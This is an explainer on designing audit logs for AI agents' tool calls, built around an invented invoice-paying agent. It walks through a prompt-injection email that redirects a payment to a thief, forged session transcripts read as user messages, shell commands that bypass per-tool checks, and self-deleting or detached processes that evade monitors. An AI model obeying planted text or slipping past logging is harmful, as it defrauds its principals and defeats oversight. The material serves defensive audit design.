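# Logging AI agents' tool calls to find unauthorised use and privilege escalation

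## Tool calls, permissions and what counts as unauthorised

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it call tools to carry out a task. A tool is any function the program offers the model, such as reading mail, querying a database or making a bank transfer. Logging an agent's tool calls means recording each request, its result and the permission behind it. Someone can later use that record to work out whether the agent did something nobody had authorised, or gained more power than anyone intended.

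Companies have logged the actions of employees and ordinary software for decades. Unauthorised use by agents is harder to find because an agent chooses its calls while it runs, based partly on text it has just read, so no programmer can list them beforehand. An agent also usually acts for someone else, often with wider permissions than that person has.

In an invented example, a company's accounts clerk uses an invoice agent with four tools. `read_inbox` returns the mail in the clerk's inbox, and `get_transactions` lists past payments. `add_payee` adds a bank account to the list of permitted recipients, and `send_money` transfers money to an account on that list. The agent may send up to 5,000 euros per transfer without approval, with no limit on the total, but a human has to approve each larger payment.

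### From the model's text to the payment

The model cannot touch a bank account. It produces text, and ordinary code does the rest. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word *harness* for all the code that executes between one call to the model and the next. That is a broad definition, and it takes in the code that writes the prompt, shortens the history and manages the agent's memory. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the March invoice from a paper supplier. One turn of the loop goes like this:

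1. The harness builds a prompt from the clerk's request, descriptions of the four tools and whatever has happened so far.
2. The model returns text that names a tool and its arguments, say `send_money` with a payee and 1,240 euros. So far this is only a proposal, and no money has moved.
3. The harness parses the proposal, applies whatever checks the company has built in, and sends the request to the program that runs the tool (the tool server).
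4. The tool server makes the transfer or refuses it, and returns a result or an error.
5. The harness turns the result into text and adds it to the next prompt. The model then proposes another call or writes its closing answer.

One bounded run of this loop, from start to end, is a *session*.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for the traffic in steps 3 and 4. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of July counts close to half a billion downloads a month across the main software kits. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that holds the conversation is the *host*. It enforces security policy, handles the user's consent and creates *clients*, each of which talks to exactly one server. Under the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the request for the clerk's payment would look roughly like this:

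```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_money",
            "arguments": {"payee": "paper-supplier", "amount_eur": 1240}}}
```

A real request also includes the protocol version and some details of the client software, but it does not identify the clerk, the invoice or the email that the invoice came in. Much of this is deliberate. The protocol's designers did not want servers to read whole conversations, so the full history stays with the host. MCP has also had no sessions of its own since July 2026. If a payment server receives `add_payee` and then `send_money` a minute later, it cannot tell from the protocol that the two requests belong together unless a developer arranges for both to include a shared identifier.

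The MCP specification requires servers to implement access controls but only recommends that clients log tool usage for audit, so a company can comply with it without keeping an audit log.

### Who is calling, and whether the call is allowed

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines whether that caller may take a particular action. People often confuse the two, and the web's error codes add to the confusion. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes an optional part of the standard in which an authorisation server issues an access token, the client attaches it to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for that server. If the token is missing or invalid, the server returns error 401, which is officially named "Unauthorized" although the problem is usually with authentication. If the token is valid but its permissions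 don't cover the request, the server returns 403, "Forbidden". In a log, a burst of 401s may just mean that a token has expired, while a burst of 403s means that a recognised caller keeps attempting actions outside its permissions.

Authentication also verifies only the credential, so someone still has to find out who used it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security guidance warns that an attacker who steals a token can make requests that look legitimate to the server.

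Security engineers usually split authorisation between two components: a policy decision point, which decides whether an action is allowed, and a policy enforcement point, which applies that decision. In the invoice company, a policy service might hold the 5,000-euro rule. When the harness queries it about a transfer of 7,200 euros, the service returns "needs approval", and the harness holds the call until a human approves it. If the 7,200 euros went out without approval, someone may have entered the limit in the policy service as 50,000, so that the harness correctly enforced a wrong decision. Or the decision may have been right and a bug in the harness let the call through. These faults need different repairs, and a log that contains only "payment sent" doesn't show which one occurred.

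The model should be neither component. If the agent's 5,000-euro limit exists only as a sentence in its prompt, any email the agent reads could lead it to ignore the limit. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity. One of them, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, is to keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try.

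### Acting for somebody else

A *principal* is the person, organisation or agent on whose authority another acts. The clerk is the invoice agent's principal, and the company is the clerk's. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to look up a supplier's tax number, it becomes that agent's principal. *Delegation* means passing on authority, ideally with limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates the two jobs of a delegation system, tying each agent to the party it acts for and limiting the authority that the agent receives.

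An easy way to delegate to an agent is to let it log in as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and objects that outside services can't detect it. The paper instead recommends an "on-behalf-of" token, which identifies the delegating user and the acting agent in separate fields. The authorisation server issues this token when the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token.

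*AI Identity* (2026) says the two fields let a server verify the full chain of principals. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) counters that such a token names the original principal but has no native way to represent the chain in between, and that a client can even obtain wider permissions than an intermediary in the chain held. Two fields are enough for one clerk and one agent, but the objection seems largely right once the invoice agent hands work to a second agent, which hands it to a third. *AI Identity* itself reports that NIST's project and industry guidelines treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a blocking gap. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth, the family of standards behind these tokens, was never designed for agents that delegate to other agents.

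Many companies do not yet face this problem because they don't record which user an agent is acting for. Their agents run under a shared service account, a single machine identity with broad permissions that serves everybody. If the whole accounts department used the invoice agent this way, the bank's records would list every transfer under "invoice-agent" without naming a clerk. Postman, which makes tools for software interfaces, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* reports that about three in ten let agents use the same credentials as their other client programs, and about four in ten had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents.

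A shared account hides who the user is and can also give them access they wouldn't otherwise have. An article in The Hacker News, contributed by the security vendor Wing Security, describes a new employee, John, whose company had deliberately limited his access to customer data. John asked the marketing team's agent to analyse why customers were leaving. The agent had broad access, so it gave him detailed records on specific customers that he couldn't have opened himself. Wing sells a product for this problem and doesn't name the company, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. Still, it illustrates a real mechanism, in which the database checks the agent's permissions and has no way to check the user's.

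### Two ways for a call to be unauthorised

Some calls break a stated permission. For example, the invoice agent might send 7,200 euros without approval, try a tool other than the four it is allowed to use, or keep making calls after someone has withdrawn its access. A program can decide these cases by comparing the call with the rule in force at the time, provided both were recorded.

Other calls stay within the agent's permissions but serve a purpose that nobody authorised. Suppose an email that looks like a reminder from the paper supplier says the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent calls `add_payee` with the new account and then sends 4,900 euros to it, but the account belongs to a thief. The calls pass every check because the agent's token is valid, the company has granted the agent both tools, the amount is under the limit and no rule requires approval.

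That email used *prompt injection*: text planted in the data an agent reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) explains why this works so often. Typical deployments are supposed to trust the developer most, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and lastly the environment (web pages, emails, tool results). But most implementations treat input from the environment as highly trusted, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion". In the invoice case, a stranger's email directed the company's money even though the stranger had no authority to instruct the agent.

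It's largely true that the company should have written better permissions. Standard OAuth permissions are crude. A scope such as `files.read`, an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), does not encode the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents or how many calls the agent may make. Newer extensions can attach the details of a specific transaction. The company could also require approval for every new payee and cap the total paid. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a scheme that checks each payment against a per-transaction limit and an aggregate limit before issuing a single-use credential. Each of these measures turns some misuse of permitted calls into a plain breach of a rule, which is much easier to catch.

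But rules won't cover every case. If the supplier had changed banks, the same two calls would have been proper, and a refusal would have annoyed the clerk. Whether the calls were proper depends on where the account number came from and what the clerk wanted, and the instruction "pay the March invoice" specifies neither. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires, but they concede that this minimum is usually not known in advance. Judging a permitted call therefore requires evidence about intent, which reasonable people will sometimes interpret differently.

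### Why a debugging trace is not an audit log

Platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse already record each model call, tool call and intermediate step an agent makes. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes these traces as developer-facing, made for debugging and monitoring. It argues that organisations need a further record of what agents did under delegated authority, even when every access check worked.

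The two records serve different purposes. A developer wants to know why the agent failed, and can often find out without knowing who approved what. A team can still debug if it keeps only one trace in ten, or deletes them all after a week. An auditor looking at the 4,900 euros wants to know who asked for the payment, which version of which rule allowed it, whether a human approved it, and whether anyone could have edited the record since.

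Some evidence suggests that ordinary logs serve the second purpose badly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a monitor built to check rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. For the invoice agent, such a monitor could flag `send_money` as a dangerous tool but could not check whether the approval for 7,200 euros came before or after the transfer.

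Chat history contains the clerk's own words, which anyone judging the agent's purpose will need. But the harness may have shortened it to fit the prompt, and a statement that the supplier has been paid is text generated by the model and may be false. A chat also doesn't normally include the credential that the harness used or the policy service's response. The payment server's log records the transfer but none of the conversation.

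An audit log therefore needs things that developers and users could do without. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds three to ordinary telemetry: an explicit record of decisions, storage that permits additions but no edits, and views designed for auditors. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out five properties that make an agent system auditable: an investigator must be able to recover what the agent did, cover its whole life cycle, check its actions against policy, assign responsibility for them, and trust that the evidence is intact. The policy check shows that the 7,200-euro transfer was a clear breach but finds none in the 4,900-euro transfer, so the investigator has to trace that transfer's account number back to the email.

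## Where to record tool calls so that none is missed

An investigator needs the `read_inbox`, `add_payee` and `send_money` calls in the log to trace the 4,900 euros back to the email. Whether the log contains them depends on where the company records tool calls. A payment passes through several programs between the model and the bank, and a log at each point has different gaps.

| Recording point | What a log there can contain | What it lacks |
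|---|---|---|
| Harness | The clerk's request, each call the model proposed, the policy decision, the result | Whatever other programs do once the harness has started them |
| Gateway between agent and tool servers | Requests and responses for every server behind it | Calls the harness refused or ran itself, and the conversation |
| Tool server | Requests to that server, the credential, what the server did | Calls to other servers, and the reason for the call |
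| Service behind the tool (here, the bank) | Transfers that took place, whichever program requested them | Attempts that never reached the bank, and the email behind a payment |
| Operating system | Processes started and files opened on that machine | The purpose of the activity, and events on other machines |

The harness is the best place for the main log because it is the only place where the clerk's words, the proposed tool call, the decision and the result are all available. The other records are mostly useful for checking the main log.

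A gateway is probably the easiest recording point to add. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) describes a proxy between the MCP client and its servers that receives every call and response without changes to the model, the host or the servers. Nobody has yet run this design, but a recent protocol change makes such a gateway easier to build. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), requests over HTTP must now include the method and the tool's name in headers, so a gateway can record a call to `send_money` without parsing the message body. A server's developer can also have the client copy chosen arguments into headers, but Model Context Protocol advises against this for sensitive values because intermediaries could read them. A log built from headers alone might therefore include a payment's amount but not the account that received it.

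A gateway also records only the traffic that passes through it. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, writes that gates that can refuse a call provide their guarantee only if every relevant call goes through them. The same condition applies to logging. If a tool server runs on the clerk's own computer and exchanges text directly with the harness, a network gateway cannot record those exchanges.

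### Why the harness writes the entry

Logging tool calls in harness code is more reliable than asking the model to keep the log, perhaps with a `write_log` tool. Harness code runs the same logging instruction every time, whatever the model has just read. The model might forget a call or describe one that never happened, and an email that gets the agent to redirect a payment could also tell it to leave the payment out of the log.

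*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) requires the deterministic code around the model to capture an event record for every operation with side effects. The paper compares this to a write-ahead log, in which a database records each change before making it. The order matters for payments too, because if the harness writes its only entry after the bank responds, a crash before that write can leave a completed transfer with no entry.

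Harness code can't protect the log if one of the agent's tools can edit the file. An operating system's kernel keeps an audit trail that the audited program cannot change. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared coding agents with operating systems and found that the agents lack this protection. In their tests, three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all loaded a forged transcript record as if it were a message from the user when resuming a session. If the invoice agent's harness did the same, anyone able to write to its session file could forge a request from the clerk. The harness should therefore send log entries to a separate service that only accepts additions, using a credential that none of the agent's tools can reach.

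### Proposed, refused and executed calls

The harness has to record both the calls an agent proposes and the calls that are executed, and link them. Logging only executed calls would omit an agent that tried ten times to send 7,200 euros and was refused each time, while a log of proposals alone would list payments that never happened.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, set out event rules for a harness that they built and published:

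- Every attempted call has a decision event, which records whether the policy allows the call, denies it or requires a human's confirmation.
- Every executed call also has a start event and an end event, and the end event records completion or failure. In the paper's notation the order is e_d ≺ e_s ≺ e_t (decision, start, end).
- A refused call has a decision event and a cancelled outcome, and must not look like an ordinary successful call.

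A stable identifier ties together the events of each call. Under these rules, part of the invoice agent's log might look like this:

```
call-41  send_money  7,200 EUR  decision: needs confirmation
call-41  send_money  7,200 EUR  cancelled: human declined
call-42  send_money  1,240 EUR  decision: allow
call-42  send_money  1,240 EUR  started
call-42  send_money  1,240 EUR  completed
call-43  send_money    310 EUR  decision: allow
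call-43  send_money    310 EUR  started
```

Call 43 has a start event but no end event, perhaps because the harness crashed or lost its connection. Only the bank can confirm whether the 310 euros left the account. Without start events, the log would have no record of the call, so nobody reading it would have a reason to ask the bank.

The paper's pseudocode doesn't quite follow the first rule. When a proposal is malformed, the harness returns an error to the model before reaching the permission decision, so the trace contains no decision event. Malformed proposals probably include calls to tools that don't exist. An agent following a planted instruction might well guess at tool names, so a harness should record these attempts too. Jin and colleagues report no quantitative evaluation, so their rules are best treated as a sensible design that still needs testing.

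Commercial products don't necessarily record all of these events. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents, describes separate events for access decisions and tool execution. The platform logs the execution event only after the tool returns and logs nothing when it starts. It logs denials as warnings but approvals at the DEBUG level, which many companies turn off in production. If DEBUG logging is off, a crash during a payment could leave no record of either the decision or the execution. An operator can also disable audit logging for a component, which then records nothing, although the access rules still apply.

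### What MCP requires

Narayan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires no audit logging of tool calls. The revision published on 28 July still only recommends that clients keep these logs, and doesn't list logging among servers' duties.

The same revision deprecates MCP's Logging feature, which let a server send log messages to the client. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, according to the Model Context Protocol release post, but new software shouldn't adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* states that nothing in the protocol replaces it. Developers should instead write to the server's standard error output or use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and logs. The change has little effect on auditing because the feature never guaranteed an entry for each call.

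The revision adds documentation on how a client can attach OpenTelemetry trace identifiers to its requests, which would let the company connect the `add_payee` call with the `send_money` call that followed a minute later. The company still has to write its own rule requiring every component to use these identifiers and keep the resulting records.

### Actions that leave no entry of their own

Suppose a developer gives the invoice agent a fifth tool, `run_shell`, so that it can convert scanned invoices. The agent runs a conversion script, and the log contains one call with a decision, a start and a successful end. But the script may also have read every file in the accounts folder, or found a saved bank credential and made transfers with it. The harness would not have logged these actions because they were not tool calls.

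The biggest gap in tool-call logging is the actions an agent takes without a separate tool call for each, and logging the calls more carefully won't close it. Nian and colleagues say an audit needs to cover file operations, database queries and external requests as well as tool calls. They propose measuring the share of all these actions that appear in the record, which they call the action coverage rate. An agent with a shell could have an entry for every tool call and still have a low rate, because the entry for a shell command may not list everything the command did.

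A shell also makes the recorded entries less reliable. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, each tool had its own access checks, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell. The log could then show a refused write followed by a seemingly unrelated shell command. The researchers also found that a task's identifier could refer to a wrapper program instead of the process doing the work. An agent could then report that a task had stopped while the process kept running, so an end event doesn't prove that the activity has ended.

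Recording in the operating system captures some of the actions that other logs miss. *AgentSight* (2025) explains that tracing tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse miss actions outside the agent's own process. Monitors of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, record these actions but lack the context to tell a harmless task from a malicious one. For example, a kernel log could show that a Python process opened 300 files, but not whether the clerk had asked for 300 conversions.

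The monitor also has to capture events as they happen. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes two ways to evade application logs. A script can run and delete itself within milliseconds, before a monitor next polls the system. Or a command can start a detached child process and exit immediately, which breaks the link between the child and the tool call that led to it. The paper's system tracks process lineage in the kernel, but it captures only process and regular-file events, so it does not capture a script's network transfers.

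For the invoice agent, it would be simpler to replace the shell with a narrow `convert_invoice` tool. If the company does need a shell, it can keep the bank credential where scripts cannot read it and block network connections that bypass the gateway. A script that tries to make a payment would then either fail or leave a record at the gateway.

### Checking the log against a second record

Nobody can establish from the agent log alone that it is complete. Zhao (2026) proves this under a simple model of an audit in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If an agent made 985 approved and logged transfers in March, its log would look the same whether or not it also made an unapproved transfer that the harness didn't log. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from the log whether the extra transfer happened. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only entries that have been written.

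The auditor needs a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes. Suppose the payment service shows 1,000 transfers in March under the agent's credential, while the agent log contains 985 completed `send_money` calls. If each call matches a different transfer, the log covers 98.5% of the transfers and the other 15 need explaining.

The auditor has to match individual transfers to log entries, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. If only 980 log entries match a transfer, there are 20 transfers without an entry and 5 entries without a transfer, yet the totals still differ by 15. *Hearsay* (2026) describes the same two-way comparison between a harness's record and a ledger written outside it. Events found only in the outside ledger are omissions, and events found only in the harness's record are fabrications or rewrites. Matching works best if the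 harness sends its call identifier to the bank as a payment reference. Otherwise the auditor has to rely on payee, amount and time, and two equal payments to the paper supplier on the same day are hard to tell apart.

An unmatched transfer does not prove misuse. In a teaching example by Zhao, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao draws no conclusion until another record identifies the sender. Retries can also cause mismatches in payment records. When a connection breaks before the response arrives, MCP requires the client to reissue the request under a new identifier. Unless the payment server recognises the repetition, the bank may pay twice for one proposed call. Mismatches are much easier to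 interpret if the agent has a credential that no person or other program uses.

Some evidence suggests that a log kept outside the harness catches faults that the harness's own log cannot. Zhao reports that in *Hearsay*, researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into a harness's record. The harness's hash chain over its own log flagged none of them, while the outside log flagged all 28. The test was small and the researchers chose the faults, but the gap is large and consistent with the logical argument.

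Reconciliation checks only actions that appear in the second record. The bank's list doesn't show which emails the agent read, so `read_inbox` calls have to be compared with the mail server's access log, and `add_payee` calls with the history of the payee list. A transfer that the agent made with the clerk's login would not be among the 1,000. Reconciliation would also not flag the 4,900 euros sent to the thief, because that payment appears correctly in both records.

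## What one log entry should contain

Comparing the agent log with the bank's records won't explain the 4,900-euro payment to the thief, so the investigator has to rely on the log entry itself. The harness needs to record the facts behind a payment when it makes the call, because by the time anyone investigates, the company may have changed the rule that allowed the payment, or the clerk may have deleted the email.

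For an ordinary payment, imagine that the clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice from a cleaning company. The agent reads the invoice in the inbox, finds the company among past payments and proposes to send it 3,600 euros. The amount is under the 5,000-euro limit, so the policy service allows the transfer without approval. A full entry for this call might look like this:

```json
{
  "entry_version": "1.0",
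  "identity": {
    "agent_instance": "invoice-agent-04",
    "agent_version": "2.3.1",
    "model": "example-model-2026-02",
    "principal": "clerk-17",
    "instructing_user": "clerk-17"
  },
  "tool": {
    "server": "payments.company.example",
    "name": "send_money",
    "definition_digest": "sha256:5be1...",
    "operation": "create_transfer",
    "arguments": {"payee": "cleaning-company", "amount_eur": 3600},
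    "object": "company-current-account",
    "recipient": "bank-account-4471"
  },
  "authorisation": {
    "decision": "allow",
    "policy": "payments",
    "policy_version": "12",
    "rule": "no-approval-up-to-5000-eur",
    "credential_id": "cred-88",
    "credential_scope": ["payees:add", "payments:send"],
    "approval": {"required": false, "id": null}
  },
  "outcome": {
    "status": "completed",
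    "transfer_id": "bank-tx-90217",
    "balance_before_eur": 48210.55,
    "balance_after_eur": 44610.55,
    "result_ref": "results/call-58"
  },
  "links": {
    "call_id": "call-58",
    "session_id": "session-2026-04-02-03",
    "sequence": 9,
    "parent": "message-1",
    "decided_at": "2026-04-02T09:31:07.412Z",
    "started_at": "2026-04-02T09:31:07.430Z",
    "ended_at": "2026-04-02T09:31:08.215Z",
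    "recorded_by": "payments-harness"
  },
  "provenance": {
    "payee": {"from": "call-57", "tool": "get_transactions",
              "trust": "company-record"},
    "amount_eur": {"from": "call-56", "tool": "read_inbox",
                   "trust": "outside-sender"}
  }
}
```

The harness can fill in most fields before it sends the request, but it can record the outcome only after the response arrives. Since the log accepts only additions, the harness writes separate decision, start and end events, and the investigator joins them by `call_id` to get the entry above. `entry_version` identifies the format, so that a program reading the log years later can determine which fields should be present.

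### Who acted, and for whom

`agent_instance` identifies one running copy of the agent. If the company runs ten copies and one of them has read a malicious email, the investigator will want to see everything else that copy did. `agent_version` covers the harness, the prompt and the configuration, so the investigator can check whether odd payments began after an update.

The `model` field should contain the model that responded, whenever the provider reports it. A provider may answer a request for a general model name with a particular dated version, and two versions may react differently to the same planted instruction. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate attributes for the requested model and the responding model, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as examples.

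`principal` is the person on whose authority the agent acts, and `instructing_user` is whoever gave this instruction. Here, the clerk is both. The fields would differ if the clerk went on leave and delegated the work to a temporary employee, who then asked the agent to pay. If the agent paid invoices on a nightly schedule, `instructing_user` would be null, but the entry would still have a principal. When the agent uses a shared service account, the bank's records identify neither person, so the agent log may be the only record that identifies the clerk.

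### What the agent asked the tool to do

The entry needs both `server` and `name` because two servers can offer tools with the same name. `definition_digest` is a hash of the tool's definition, a short value computed from the text that changes if the text is altered. The model chooses tools based on their descriptions, so whoever runs the payment server could change the agent's behaviour by editing the description of `send_money`. If the digest differs between Monday and Tuesday, the investigator knows the definition changed and can compare the two versions if the company kept copies.

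The `operation` field is useful for a broad tool such as a database client, where reading a table and deleting it may both appear as calls to `run_query`. It is redundant for `send_money`, which does only one thing.

The `arguments` field contains exactly what the harness sent. The `object` is the thing the call acts on, in this case the account that pays, and the `recipient` is the account that receives the money. Because these have their own fields, an auditor can search for a recipient across many tools without learning that one uses `payee` and another uses `to`. The fields can also add information. The agent identified the payee as `cleaning-company`, and the harness looked up that payee's account before making the call. If someone later changes the account on the payee list, the entry will still show which account received the 3,600 euros.

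### What permitted the call

`decision` is the policy service's response, and the next three fields identify the rule behind it. If 7,200 euros was paid out without approval, the investigator could open version 12 of the policy and check whether the limit was wrong or the harness had failed to enforce it. The entry needs the version as well as the policy's name because someone may have corrected the limit since the payment.

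`credential_id` identifies the access token without containing it, since anyone who found the token in the log could use it. `credential_scope` lists what the token permits. This token also permits adding payees, which the cleaning invoice didn't require. The company can compare scopes with actual calls over a few months to find and remove permissions that the agent never uses.

`approval` contains an explicit `false` because an empty field could mean either that the payment needed no approval or that somebody approved it and the harness lost the record. For a payment of 7,200 euros, `id` would point to a separate approval record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each approval to the exact payee and amount. Otherwise, a manager's approval of 7,200 euros for the paper supplier could appear to justify a transfer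 to anybody.

The approval field is also useless if the harness never asks for approval. Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals in public collections of recorded agent runs. They found none in the 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection tests. Each of those runs has a single user message at the start, so the user cannot respond to a proposed action. The policy in τ-bench, another collection, requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything, and 1,039 of its 1,980 runs (52.5%) contained words of permission before the change.

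In τ-bench, approvals appeared only as chat text, and none of the 26 tools was designed to record them. A harness that asks the clerk's manager to approve a payment should record the payee, the amount, the manager's identity and the time, rather than leave the approval only in the chat.

### What the call did

`status` records what the tool server reported, and a server may report success when it has only accepted the request. If the bank rejects the transfer an hour later, the harness should add a new event with the same `call_id` and leave the original unchanged. `transfer_id` lets the investigator look up the payment at the bank. The two balances show that 3,600 euros left the account, although on a busy account that amount could include another payment made between the two readings.

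The outcome and the policy decision need separate fields because a permitted call can fail. Each entry in the audit log of a Microsoft toolkit has an `outcome` (success, failure, denied or error) and a `policy_decision`. The `policy_decision` is human-readable text such as "allowed", so a company using the toolkit would still want to add the policy's version.

`result_ref` points to the tool's full response, which the company stores elsewhere. This response is a few lines for `send_money`, but for `read_inbox` it is the text of the emails, which may be the only evidence that the agent read a planted instruction. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive content, partly because it lets the company restrict access to the content without restricting the rest of the log.

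### When it happened and what led to it

`call_id` links the events of one call, `session_id` groups the calls from one run, and `sequence` gives the order of events. Timestamps alone can't reliably establish that order because two events can fall in the same millisecond and clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly. A gap in the sequence numbers also indicates a lost entry.

`parent` identifies whatever led directly to the call, here the clerk's message. If the invoice agent had delegated the payment to a second agent, `parent` would identify the delegating call.

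The entry includes three times because permissions can change while a call waits. Here the harness started the transfer 18 milliseconds after the decision. If it had waited twenty minutes, someone might have withdrawn the agent's access by then, and a single timestamp would hide the delay. `recorded_by` identifies the program that wrote the entry, which helps an auditor judge whether the agent could have influenced it.

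### Where the values came from

The provenance fields show that the payee came from the company's payment history and the amount from an outside sender's email, which is normal for an invoice. In the theft, the payee in `send_money` would lead back to the `add_payee` call a minute earlier, and the account number in that entry would lead back to the fake reminder. Without these fields, the investigator would have to look for the account number in every email the agent had opened.

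The fields that record where a value came from are the hardest to fill in. The model returns only text, so the harness has no direct record of where the model found an account number. It can search earlier results for the same value, but if the number appears in both an email and the payment history, the search can't show which one the model used. The harness should then record both. It should base the `trust` label on how the text arrived, not on its appearance, because an attacker can format a line in an email to resemble a directory entry. Kekatos and colleagues got past a simple provenance check this way.

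### Three published formats

A company doesn't have to invent all its fields. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard format for agent logs. The first version, from March 2026, has eleven mandatory fields:

- `record_id`, `parent_record_id` and `prev_hash`: an identifier for the record, the identifier of the previous record, and a digest of the previous record, which helps reveal later changes.
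- `timestamp` and `session_id`: when the event happened, and in which run.
- `agent_id` and `agent_version`: which agent acted, and which version of its software was running.
- `action_type` and `action_detail`: whether the event was a tool call, a tool response, a decision, a delegation, an escalation, an error or a lifecycle event (such as the start of a session), with details specific to that type.
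- `outcome`: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated.
- `trust_level`: a grade from L0 to L4 for how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity.

A revision from August adds a twelfth field, `record_phase`, which shows whether the record was written before, during or after the action. Sharif explains that under the March version the program could write every record after the action, so a log could fully comply without containing any evidence that a policy check had stopped anything.

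Kekatos and colleagues also propose twelve fields, but for a different purpose. They want to give automated monitors enough information to check rules about the history of a run, such as "pay only accounts that appeared in earlier company records". For the cleaning company's payment, the twelve fields might contain:

```
timestamp      2026-04-02T09:31:07.430Z
actor          invoice-agent-04
tool           send_money
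action         transfer
object         company-current-account
recipient      bank-account-4471
source         call-57 (get_transactions)
approval_id    none
session_id     session-2026-04-02-03
state_before   balance 48,210.55 EUR
state_after    balance 44,610.55 EUR
trust_domain   company-record
```

OpenTelemetry's conventions have the broadest purpose of the three, because developers also use them for debugging and performance. They describe each operation as a *span*, a timed record that links to the operation that started it. Each tool call gets its own span, usually inside the span for the agent's run.

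| Information | Sharif (August version) | Kekatos and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and its version | Required | `actor`, no version | On the agent's span, if available |
| Model | Optional | None | On the agent's span, if available |
| Principal and instructing user | None | None besides `actor` | None |
| Tool name | Required | `tool` | Recommended |
| Version of the tool's definition | Optional | None | None, but the description is recommended |
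| Arguments | Required, as a hash | Only `object` and `recipient` | Off unless someone turns them on |
| Policy decision | `outcome`, in a record written before the action | None | None |
| Policy version | Optional policy identifier | None | None |
| Credential | Optional, mechanism only | None | None |
| Approval | No field of its own | `approval_id` | None |
| Status | Required | None | Error type, if the call failed |
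| Effect or result | Hash of the response | `state_before`, `state_after` | Off unless someone turns it on |
| Session | Required | `session_id` | On the agent's span, if available |
| Order and parent | Identifier of the previous record | Only `timestamp` | Parent span |
| Provenance | None | `source`, `trust_domain` | None |

None of the three would be enough for the invoice company. Even together, they have no dedicated field for the user who gave the instruction or for the credential's scope.

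### The payment as an Agent Audit Trail record

Leaving out identifiers, times and the digest of the previous record, a minimal record of the payment under the August draft would look roughly like this:

```json
{"action_type": "tool_call",
 "action_detail": {"tool_name": "send_money",
                   "parameters_hash": "71ac03..."},
 "outcome": "success",
 "trust_level": "L2",
 "record_phase": "post_execution"}
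```

An auditor can see that the agent used `send_money` successfully, but not whom it paid or how much. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records, mainly for privacy, so the log includes these details only as part of a hash, which can't be turned back into text.

An auditor who has the bank's list could guess the arguments for each transfer, hash them and look for a match. But changing a single character changes the hash, and the draft doesn't specify how a program should write out the arguments before hashing them. If the harness wrote `3600` and the auditor tried `3600.00`, the hashes would differ for the same payment.

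The draft does let a company keep raw data in a separate system, linked by `record_id` and with its own access controls. The auditor could then read the payee there and use the hash to check that nobody had changed it. This is a reasonable design, similar to `result_ref` in the entry above. However, the draft treats the separate system as an option for debugging, and a company should treat it as mandatory for auditing payments.

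The draft also records too little about authorisation. A tool-call record's `authorization` field is optional and contains only the mechanism, such as `bearer_token` or `api_key`, so it would have the same value for the cleaning company's payment, the payment to the thief and an unapproved transfer of 7,200 euros. The mandatory `trust_level`, whose levels come from another draft by the same author, grades how well someone has verified the agent's identity. An agent at the highest level can still make a payment that nobody authorised.

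A separate decision record can identify the policy in a `policy_ref` field, but this field is also optional. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the August version requires a record of the authorisation decision before any action that moves money. This is an improvement, but an agent that pays supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the company would have to adopt the rule voluntarily.

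The August version also gives `outcome` two meanings. "Success" means the agent had permission to proceed if the record was written before the action, and that the action finished if it was written afterwards. Counting successful payments without checking `record_phase` would therefore include any payment that the harness allowed but never made because it crashed. Separate fields for the decision and the status avoid this problem.

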